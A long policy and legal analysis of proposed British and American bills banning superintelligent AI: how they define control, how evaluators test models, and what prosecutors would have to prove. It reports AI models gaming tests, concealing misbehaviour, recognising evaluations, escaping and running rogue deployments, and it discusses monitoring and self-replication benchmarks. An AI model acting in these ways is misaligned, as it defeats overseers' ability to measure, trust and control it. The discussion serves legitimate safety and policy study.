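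The order's sentence covers only safeguards that stop users from exploiting a model. It leaves out those that stop the model from acting on the world, such as isolation or an off switch, which matter most for the order's third example of danger, the evasion of human control. Scharre's argument doesn't extend to these safeguards, because a few hundred dollars' worth of training can't remove a locked building. A drafter might therefore count only safeguards that would be hard to defeat. This test could work for human attackers, but it is less helpful when the system itself is the attacker, because a court would need to know what the system could do before it could say how hard a safeguard would be for it to defeat.

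The American bills offer only hints. S. 2938, the testing bill in the U.S. Congress, would have officials assess the potential for "controlled AI systems" to reach ASI. Its drafters evidently thought that a system could start out under control and later become ASI, but the bill doesn't specify whether control has to fail first. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any ASI. Both remedies act on the system itself, which suggests that the sponsors would not accept stronger containment as an alternative.

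The British bill also addresses safeguards in a clause outside the definition. Under clause 7(3)(b), it is no defence to the offence of intentionally developing ASI that the work followed codes of practice, self-regulatory commitments or other arrangements that the law did not require and that were supposed to limit the risk. A company therefore couldn't use its own safety policy as a defence.

The company could still argue that its system could never cause serious damage from inside a sealed laboratory. The prosecution must prove that the company was working towards an ASI system, which under clause 3 means a system that "can" cause such damage. Clause 7(3) would not bar the argument, because it restricts only defences and the company would be denying part of the offence. A court might reject the argument on the ground that Parliament plainly meant to disregard voluntary safeguards, but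 it would have to infer that, because clause 3 doesn't mention them.

Clause 8(4)(a), which deals with recklessness, is more exact. A court must consider how adequate the developer's extra precautions were, except those designed "to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent" the development of ASI. A developer would get credit for filtering hacking manuals out of its training data to avoid building ASI, but not for improving the sandbox meant to contain it.

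That distinction is sensible, but it works only if clause 3 ignores safeguards. Suppose clause 3 takes them into account, so that a system in a strong enough sandbox is not ASI because it can no longer do any damage. The sandbox has then prevented the development of an ASI system, and the developer gets credit for it after all. A court would have to decide whether containment counts under clause 3 before it could apply clause 8(4)(a), and this is the closest the bill comes to being circular in substance.

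Clause 9, on deploying or operating ASI, has no provision about safeguards, although they matter most at deployment. Steps to reduce risk appear again in clause 17(4)(c), which applies at sentencing, after conviction. Adding one sentence to clause 3 would remove most of the uncertainty. It would require courts to disregard any measure that a developer or operator uses to restrict the system.

### Flammable, toxic and uncontrollable

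Defenders of these definitions can reasonably reply that the law is full of dispositional terms, words for what a thing would do under certain conditions, and that courts apply them without trouble. Petrol in a sealed steel drum can't burn, but it is still flammable. Under the United Nations system for classifying chemicals, a liquid is flammable if its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour catches fire in a standard test, is no higher than 93 °C. The drum doesn't affect the classification because the test fixes the conditions. Regulators often rely on a test for poisons too, using the dose that kills half of a group of test animals.

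The same approach would resolve the case of the two buildings. A model in a sealed laboratory could be ASI just as petrol in a drum is flammable, and moving the model would not change whether it is ASI.

Whether an AI system can defeat the police depends on the police, whereas petrol is flammable however good the local fire brigade is. The law can still use a term that depends on an opponent if it defines the opponent in advance. American standards for police body armour test vests against specified bullets at specified speeds, so a vest doesn't lose its rating when criminals buy more powerful guns.

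Suppose regulators fixed a standard opponent at 55 on the imaginary scale. The model scoring 60 would be ASI in both buildings and in both states, whatever happened to the sandbox or the police. But this standard would misclassify some systems. The strong state would have to ban a system that its authorities could handle, while the weak state would permit one scoring 53 that its authorities couldn't stop. A treaty could set the opponent at the level of its weakest member, which would protect every member but also ban more systems.

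An actual law would need to fix at least these conditions:

- **Resources.** The test has to specify how many copies of the system run, for how long, and with what money, tools and network access. More than a thousand agents took part in the July escape, and one alone might not have managed it.
- **Built-in restraints.** Testers need to know whether to strip out a model's trained refusals first, and how much they may spend on doing so.
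- **Human help.** A system may be able to disable a police network with a skilled hacker's assistance but not without it. The British bill settles this for precursor skills, which the system must be able to exercise "independently". People may supply resources or access, or carry out the system's directions, but may not meaningfully direct the important steps. Clause 3 has no such rule.
- **The opponent.** The law could use the police and army as they stood on a certain date, which is stable but goes out of date, or as they are now, which is accurate but keeps moving. It would also have to specify whether they have AI of their own.
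- **The success rate.** Half may be a reasonable benchmark for a poison. A one-in-a-hundred chance of overthrowing the government may already be too high.

The drafts only partly specify the test conditions. S. 2938 requires tests, carried out by teams as expert as "sophisticated malicious actors", that match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) that officials expect in the real world. This specifies how hard people will try to unlock a system, but not how hard anyone will try to stop it afterwards. Clause 13(3) of the British bill lets the Home Secretary prescribe test methods and thresholds as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a precursor skill has improved. Clause 3 has no similar provision, so the court would have to choose the conditions at trial, too late for the developer to comply with them.

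With the conditions fixed, the control element becomes a capability element that measures the system against a standard opponent. That is much less objectionable if the drafters state it openly in the law. They would lose the automatic exemption for systems that people keep under control, but changing circumstances could still matter in other parts of the law. Under clause 29 of the British bill, the Home Secretary may order a developer to stop or restrict an activity if a precursor skill is approaching a level that threatens national security. The order can last six months at a time, and the developer need not have broken any rule. A test that changes with circumstances does less damage here than in clause 3, because a minister can withdraw the order when safeguards improve and nobody becomes a criminal merely because safeguards got worse.

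### Control as the condition for lifting a ban

A one-sentence statement published in October 2025 uses control differently. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025).

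The statement defines superintelligence by capability alone, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz). Control appears only as a condition for ending the ban.

This makes the definition independent of a system's surroundings. A superintelligence is still a superintelligence in a sealed laboratory or in a country with an excellent army. A developer who claims to have it under control offers a reason to lift the ban, but the system remains prohibited in the meantime. Under the statement, disagreement among experts also keeps the ban in place, whereas it would help the defendant if a criminal offence required proof that the system could escape control.

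But the hard questions about control remain, and someone would have to answer them before lifting the ban. The sentence doesn't specify who has to be able to control the system. Scientists might agree that superintelligence would be safe in three isolated laboratories and nowhere else, and the differences between buildings and states would then matter again. The sentence also doesn't specify how broad the consensus has to be or who decides that it exists, and it has no provision for restoring the ban if scientists change their minds. A statute would have to settle these questions, which a public statement can leave open.

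Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a related criticism. According to Mowshowitz, he argued that any version of the policy specific enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign". The treaty by Scher and colleagues supports him to some extent. They present it as what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice, and it limits training runs to less compute than some existing models used. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit. Many people who would sign a sentence against uncontrollable superintelligence might hesitate over that. But Ball's point is about the politics, and it doesn't show that the specific version would be a mistake.

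Sanders has also proposed a ban with a condition for lifting it. In March 2026 a draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted the October statement in support of a halt to building AI data centres. He introduced the bill the next day as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The halt would last until Congress passed legislation to safeguard the public from AI. People can fairly easily check whether someone is building a data centre and whether Congress has passed a law, though they could still argue about whether the law was good enough. His September bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with no such condition. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence was controllable, it would stay illegal until Congress changed the law.

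## Whether a system can be tested against the definition in advance

Even if drafters had settled every question about safeguards and standard opponents, and everyone agreed on what counts as defeating human control, a regulator would still have to find out whether a particular system could do it. The regulator could assess this before the developer trains the system, after training but before release, or once people are using it.

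### Before training

A model can't be tested before it has been trained. A regulator can read the developer's code, look through the training data and calculate how much compute the run will use, but can't tell from these what the finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues write in the notes to their treaty that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities, so they limit compute instead. They deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to become dangerous, which means it bans some training runs that they think would probably be harmless.

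Forecasters predict the general trend in AI capabilities better than they predict what an individual model will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. The non-profit METR runs the best-known measurements of this kind, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over a year, tasks would become about 3.3 times as long at the slower rate and eight times as long at the faster one. A regulator deciding whether to license a training run would need to know which rate to use, but could not tell from either one whether the new model would be able to disable a police network.

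The treaty reduces the need for prediction by letting inspectors test models during training. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the coalition's technical body could ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, and pause the run if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This is better than guessing from a plan, but a checkpoint shows only what the model can do so far, and further training may add abilities. Scher and colleagues also insist on stopping before a dangerous system exists, because after that governments would have to control its use as well as the training of its successors.

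### Testing component skills

Evaluators can run a model once it exists, but no test measures whether it "could circumvent the authorities", so they test skills it would probably need. The *International AI Safety Report* lists several, including planning and acting autonomously, deceiving and persuading people, evading oversight and copying itself. Experts disagree about which combination of skills would be enough, and at what level.

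The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured skills needed for self-replication using RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 evaluations. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified, and UK AISI warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

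Scores on separate skills are also hard to combine. Suppose an escape had four stages and a model succeeded at each of them 60 per cent of the time. If the stages were independent, a single attempt would succeed about 13 per cent of the time, and ten independent attempts would give about a 75 per cent chance of at least one escape. But the attempts may not be independent. One failure might alert the defenders and ruin the other nine attempts, or all ten might fail for the same reason, and benchmark scores don't show which of these is more likely.

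METR measures general ability at software work. It gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this method. In 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

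Models sometimes exploit flaws in a test or underperform on purpose, so a score can overstate or understate what they can do. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how the evaluators scored attempts that broke the rules of a task:

| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | Estimated 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval 5 to 40) |
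| Discard them | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. A law with a 50-hour threshold would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the three scoring rules. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The conclusion was probably sensible, but the test itself did little to support it.

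METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on these newer evaluations and finds that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators can measure coding ability fairly well because a computer can check the answer. Outmanoeuvring a government would take a good deal of judgement, which is harder to score.

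### Testing what a system tends to do

None of the draft definitions requires a tendency to disobey, but a regulator would still want to know whether a system has one, because a capable system that resists its operators is a more urgent problem than one that obeys them. METR concentrated on capabilities when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol because it judged that limited ability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. It expects tendencies to matter more as models become more capable.

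In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested for one such tendency, sabotage of safety research, by putting four leading models to work as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do the work. UK AISI later used an improved version of the method on early copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before their release, so a regulator could get such evidence in time to act on it.

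Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. This was most common in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, where a regulator would most want reliable results.

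Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. A regulator could demand access to those workings by law, but interpreting them is still a research problem that access wouldn't solve.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard test results can be to interpret. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR considers it impossible to rule this out with ordinary testing before release. A careful evaluator sometimes has to treat both good and bad behaviour as grounds for suspicion, but a statute can hardly do so.

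### From test results to a defeated government

The final step is overcoming the British police and armed forces, and nobody can test it safely, because a realistic trial would have to give the AI system a real chance of succeeding. An exercise against a mock police network is safe, but somebody then has to argue that the result would apply to the real one.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how well existing studies support that kind of argument. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered the whole of that property, and produced findings that would hold outside the experiment.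 They settled disagreements by majority vote.

The reviewers rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of loss of control. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its findings would hold in the real world. For the most dangerous properties, the reviewers think responsible researchers may never be able to produce evidence that meets this standard. A regulator who insisted on such evidence would therefore be requiring an experiment that is too dangerous to run.

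Some of the ratings also depended on how strict the scoring was. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made this "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and the later results for Mythos Preview suggest that the rating is already out of date for at least one part of situational awareness, the ability to recognise tests.

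Engineers certify structures against disasters without staging them. They can test a sample of steel and calculate how a bridge will behave in a storm because a well-tested theory connects the steel's properties to the bridge's behavior. AI evaluators have no such theory. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that even if experts agreed on thresholds for separate capabilities, those capabilities might interact in ways nobody yet understands.

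In practice, evaluators combine tests with expert judgement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to internal models and private information about how the companies monitored the agents. They asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible but that the agents couldn't make them highly robust to shutdown attempts.

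This is closer to the legal question than a benchmark score, and probably the best model for a regulator to copy. But it depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important. A regulator with powers to demand evidence could avoid both compromises, though it would still have to interpret what it received.

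Experts can disagree about whether even a numerical threshold has been met. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when AI has plausibly made overall progress in AI capabilities twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

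METR had a similar disagreement with the company about an earlier date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle these disagreements. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Even so, the rate of progress inside one company is far easier to observe than the outcome of a contest between an AI system and a state.

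### Showing that an ability is missing

A single success shows that a model can break into a test network, but a failure may mean that the evaluators used a poor prompt, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. UK AISI reports that in late 2024 a better harness (the software around a model) raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 per cent. An evaluator who had tested only with a basic harness would have missed this improvement. UK AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

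Evaluators also need many trials to show that a model is unlikely to succeed at a task. UK AISI normally has a model try each task ten times. If the model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 1 per cent, and even a 1 per cent chance of success against a government would be alarming. The result would also apply only to the task and tools they had used.

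Evaluators can more easily show that a model lacks a capability when it falls far short of the required level. If a model can't finish an hour's work without losing track, they don't need 300 trials to conclude that it couldn't carry out a campaign against the army. Evaluators could rely on that margin for years, but it shrinks as models improve.

Under the control element, a developer who wants to be sure that its system is legal has to show that the system *cannot* defeat the authorities, which is harder than showing that it can. A regulator trying to show that it can has nearly as much difficulty, because a successful laboratory test proves only that the system has one of the skills it would need.

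### What a proof could establish

Tests can't easily show that a system lacks an ability, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no general procedure could prove this by analysing the program either. Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2021, builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

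No checker can always tell whether a program would harm people. If one existed, its owner could use it to find out, for any harmless program P, whether P ever stops. The owner would write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if P stops, so checking it for harm would show whether P stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every P.

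The argument rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, but a regulator doesn't need one. Some programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints the date and exits. For harder cases, the regulator can use a procedure with three answers, "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown", and refuse permission unless the answer is "safe". Such a procedure would reject some harmless systems, but Turing's result doesn't rule it out.

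Turing's result also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle somebody could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. This is little help in practice, since even one kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible states. The difficulty of testing real AI systems therefore comes more from their size and complexity, and the complexity of the world they act in, than from a law of logic.

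A regulator could therefore require developers to build systems that people can check. The *International AI Safety Report* describes early research on this, including safety cases, which are arguments meant to show with high confidence that a model is unlikely to subvert control. Other researchers are trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own and is trustworthy by design. Neither approach is ready. Scher and colleagues point out that training sets billions of numbers inside a model and that nobody can say with certainty why the model made a particular choice. A strict requirement would prohibit nearly every leading model today, which some supporters of a ban would regard as an advantage. Developers also could not defend themselves by saying that nobody could have known what their system would do, since they chose to build one that nobody could check.

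### How many flagged models would be covered

Even a good test produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which two really meet the legal definition. The test correctly flags 90 per cent of the models that meet the definition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of those that don't (its specificity). On average, the results would be:

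| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the definition | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Does not meet it | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| Total | 51.7 | 948.3 | 1,000 |

The regulator would flag about 52 models, and about two of them would be ASI. A flagged model would have only a 3.5 per cent chance of meeting the definition. If the errors were independent, the regulator would also have a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two real cases.

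A second test of the same quality, applied only to the flagged models, would leave about four models flagged, each with roughly a 40 per cent chance of being a real case. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both relied on the same benchmark, the second might repeat the errors of the first. Requiring a model to fail both tests would also raise the chance of missing at least one real case to about 34 per cent.

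Screening models before testing them helps more. If the regulator could narrow the candidates to the 20 most powerful models without excluding either of the two real cases, the original test would flag about three models, two of them correctly. This is one argument for using compute to decide which models to test, even if compute is a poor way to define ASI.

The figures of 90 and 95 per cent are invented, and a real regulator would struggle to replace them with measured ones. Doctors measure a test's sensitivity by trying it on patients known to have the disease. There are no confirmed ASI systems to try a test on, and supporters of the ban wouldn't want there to be any. A regulator could estimate the false-alarm rate from models that everyone accepts are harmless, but would have to guess how many dangerous ones the test would miss.

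### After release

Companies use their models internally before releasing them, so the release date does not mark when use begins. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report around this and plans to assess companies periodically, whether or not they are about to release a model. A rule that required tests only before public release would not cover the period of internal use, when a company's own staff and computers are most exposed. Even testing can be dangerous, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July showed.

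Evidence improves once people put a system to work, because it then faces real tasks for long periods. By monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found some of the model's worst behaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In his testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents, Chris Painter (2026) urged policymakers to base their decisions on the observed behaviour of AI systems.

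Users may give a released model better tools than its evaluators did, which makes the earlier test results out of date. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), nobody can recall every copy. UK AISI notes that users can also switch off any separate monitoring. A regulator who then found that the model met the definition could punish the developer but might not be able to enforce the ban.

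Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring and incident reporting after release, but warn that in the most severe cases people might not detect the loss of control or be able to recover from it. The federal agency that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor leading systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle", according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office. Continued monitoring is more realistic than a single test before launch, but it also means that a developer could pass every test before release and learn years later that its system had been illegal all along.

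## What a prosecutor or a treaty body would have to prove

A regulator who is unsure about a test result can order another test, but jurors in an English criminal trial have to acquit unless the evidence makes them sure of guilt. An invented case shows how hard it would be for prosecutors to meet that standard under ControlAI's bill, if Parliament passed it as drafted.

### The case against Larkfield

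Suppose a London company called Larkfield trains a model to find and repair flaws in software, and keeps it in a sealed laboratory. After a tip-off, the Home Secretary sends inspectors under clause 25, which lets them operate and test the system. During their test, the model breaks into a copy of a police communications network and shuts the copy down. Prosecutors charge Larkfield and its chief scientist with intentionally developing ASI.

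The act itself is easy to prove because training leaves logs, electricity bills and chip rental contracts. Clause 38 requires only that a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. A prosecutor would not have to show that Larkfield finished the model, because clause 7 covers "activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of, an ASI system".

Prosecutors then have to prove that Larkfield's work was designed to produce an ASI system. Under clause 3, that means a system able to do serious damage to British security by defeating the authorities. The inspectors have shown only that the model can shut down one imitation network. Larkfield's experts would testify that real police officers would notice, switch to spare radios and cut the power. The prosecution's experts would answer that a thousand copies of the model working together would leave officers no time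 to do so. The defence could also attack the error rates of the tests. A juror who found both sides plausible would have to vote to acquit.

The bill may also keep the best evidence out of court. Inspectors can forbid a company from watching their tests or keeping the detailed results, and clause 25(7) lets the Home Secretary disclose only "high-level or aggregated conclusions". The secrecy is sensible, since a developer that knew the tests could train its model to do badly on them. But defendants are entitled to challenge the evidence against them, and Larkfield's lawyers can't do that without seeing the tests. Clause 37 lets prosecutors use information from inspections, but the draft doesn't reconcile this with clause 25(7). A judge might make the prosecution choose between revealing the tests and dropping the charge.

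Under clause 7(2), work meant to improve certain precursor skills, including hacking, counts as work designed to facilitate ASI. A prosecutor who relied on this clause would not have to prove anything about control.

### What the chief scientist intended

In English law, people intend a result if they act in order to bring it about. Since the House of Lords decided *R v Woollin* in 1998, a jury in a murder trial may also find intention if the result was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Larkfield's chief scientist wanted software that repairs flaws, and her emails show that she expected the model to stay in its laboratory. She would say that she can't have intended to build something defined by its power to defeat the state, because she was sure that the model had no such power.

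This argument depends on what she believed. If she thought the model could cripple the police but would never do so without orders, the argument fails, because clause 3 covers what a system can do whether or not it obeys. Her mistake is about the law, which is no excuse. But if she thought the police would easily defeat the model, she was mistaken about a fact and did not intend to build ASI. The same would be true if she trusted the laboratory's safeguards to contain the model and the court decided that safeguards count under clause 3.

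Intent would be harder to prove under a law that defined banned AI by its escape from the developer's control. Companies want products they can direct, so hardly anyone except a saboteur would intend to build such a system. The developers most at risk of losing control may well be the overconfident ones, who would argue in their defence that they expected to keep it.

A prosecutor could also argue that Larkfield only needs to have intended the activities, and that "designed to" describes their likely result, whatever anybody hoped. With a life sentence at stake, a judge would probably reject this reading, because English courts presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament makes plain that it does not.

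Clause 9, on deploying or operating ASI, is weaker still. It requires intention, and the bill has no offence of recklessly operating an ASI system. If a bank rented Larkfield's model, ignored warnings about it and honestly believed it harmless, the bank would probably commit no offence under clause 9.

### Recklessness

The bill has a second offence for developers. Clause 7(1)(b) covers anyone who works "with reckless disregard to the risk" of developing ASI or facilitating its development. Clause 8 requires that the risk was substantial and that the defendant failed to consider it properly, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

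Disagreement among experts now helps the prosecution. Jurors no longer have to be sure that Larkfield was building ASI, only that there was a substantial risk of it. If several respectable experts think the model might qualify, their opinion is some evidence of that risk. The chief scientist's confidence is no defense if a reasonable expert would have stopped. The court must consider any warnings and test results she ignored, and it must disregard precautions that were meant to contain ASI once it existed.

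Prosecutors would have plenty of evidence of what the industry knew about AI's risks, but the charge would concern one company's work on one model. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. They also quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in 2015 called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". These remarks are about where AI may lead, and a scientist can sincerely believe that superintelligence might kill everyone while also believing that her own model is nowhere near superintelligence.

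Clause 8 is also broader than recklessness usually is in English law. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set light to newspapers and burned down a shop without realising that the fire might spread. Since then, recklessness has generally meant knowing about a risk and unreasonably taking it. Clause 8 would also cover a developer who never noticed the risk because she "failed to give due consideration" to it. It would compare her with a reasonable person of the same expertise, which avoids the unfairness of judging children as adults, but the bill would still allow a life sentence for something close to negligence. English law already allows a life sentence for gross negligence manslaughter, but that offence requires a death.

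The draft doesn't define "substantial". A court might decide that a 1 per cent risk is substantial when national security is at stake, or it might require a risk closer to an even chance. The lower threshold could cover much of the frontier AI industry. "Facilitating" widens the offence further, because a university that published a better training method might help someone else build ASI. A presumption based on improved precursor skills would settle some of these cases in the prosecution's favour.

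The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, and breaching them in a way connected with the risk would establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. But the bill does not give matching protection to a company that complies. Larkfield could take every prescribed precaution and still face trial because a reasonable developer would have done more.

Employees are in a worse position than the company. Under clause 22, anyone who participates in activities that contribute to another person's offence counts as having committed it too. To avoid liability, an engineer must show that she did not intend to take part in anything that might contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies publicly endorsed the American bill. A British engineer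 who issued a similar warning and kept her job would struggle to claim that she could not have known. Clause 24 gives whistle-blowers immunity, but only from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, and the main ASI offences are in Part 2. Ministers could presumably correct that in regulations, but an engineer would want to know whether she was protected before calling the police.

### Proof that comes too late

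The experts' disagreement would end only if an AI system actually disabled the police, the army and the government, and by then there might be no authority able to arrest the developer. In the cases that most worry the bill's supporters, a conviction therefore has to come before conclusive proof exists. Trials after the event are still possible in milder cases, because clause 3 covers a system that gets round a single authority and does serious damage.

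Criminal law often applies before any harm occurs. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person who tries to commit a serious crime is guilty after doing something "more than merely preparatory", even if the crime turns out to have been impossible. The Terrorism Act 2006 goes further and allows a life sentence for preparing an act of terrorism. In such trials, the defendant's purpose justifies a conviction even without harm. Prosecutors can produce the bomb ingredients and the messages about a target, and they don't need to explain why a bomb is dangerous. In the Larkfield case, no harm has occurred and nobody at the company wanted any. Prosecutors can point only to the risk, so they would probably rely on the recklessness offence far more than on the intentional one.

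Ministers could act on much less evidence than a jury needs:

| Route under the British bill | What the government must show | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional development, clause 7(1)(a) | The defendant intended work designed to develop ASI or facilitate its development | Life in prison |
| Reckless development, clause 7(1)(b) | There was a substantial risk of ASI, and a reasonable expert would have stopped | Life in prison |
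| Deployment or operation, clause 9 | The system is ASI, and the defendant intentionally deployed or operated it | Life in prison |
| Suspension notice, clause 26 | The Home Secretary reasonably believes that a breach has happened or is likely, and that continuing creates a material risk | Two years in prison for defying the notice |

A suspension notice could have stopped Larkfield within days of the inspection. The bill would probably prevent more danger through these notices than through trials, but the penalty for breaching one is oddly low, at most two years in prison. Obstructing an inspector or concealing information carries the same maximum. A developer who feared a life sentence would therefore have good reason to wipe the servers and plead guilty to the lesser offence, although a jury might treat the wiped servers as evidence on the more serious charge.

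### Severe penalties and unclear words

The British bill's maximum fine, £18 million or 10 per cent of turnover for larger companies, could be more than a start-up earns in a year. Clause 18 applies the same penalties, including life imprisonment, to people who work on automating AI research, even if no ASI is in prospect. Ignoring the prescribed precautions is meant to carry only a fine. But clause 20 attaches that fine to an offence under clause 13(7), and the offence is in clause 13(9), so read literally, the bill sets no penalty for it.

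The Sanders–Casar bill, which provides for 20-year prison sentences and forced dissolution, also covers reckless violations, Reason notes. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison is reasonable as a measure of the danger they fear, but the nuclear offense is easier to prove because physicists agree on what a nuclear weapon is and a prosecutor can show a jury its parts.

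American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice or to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with previous violent felonies. A felony counted if it presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury", so judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing the crime, estimate how dangerous that was and decide how much danger was enough. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the court struck down a similar clause that officials used to deport people, although its wording, "substantial risk", was a little firmer.

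The second limb of the Sanders–Casar definition has some of the same faults. Jurors would have to imagine the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which has never happened, and decide what capabilities are "sufficient" for it. But under *Johnson*, most laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct are acceptable. A jury in an ASI case would examine a real system and a real company's conduct, so the limb would probably survive a challenge to the whole provision. A defendant whose system was near the borderline would have a better case.

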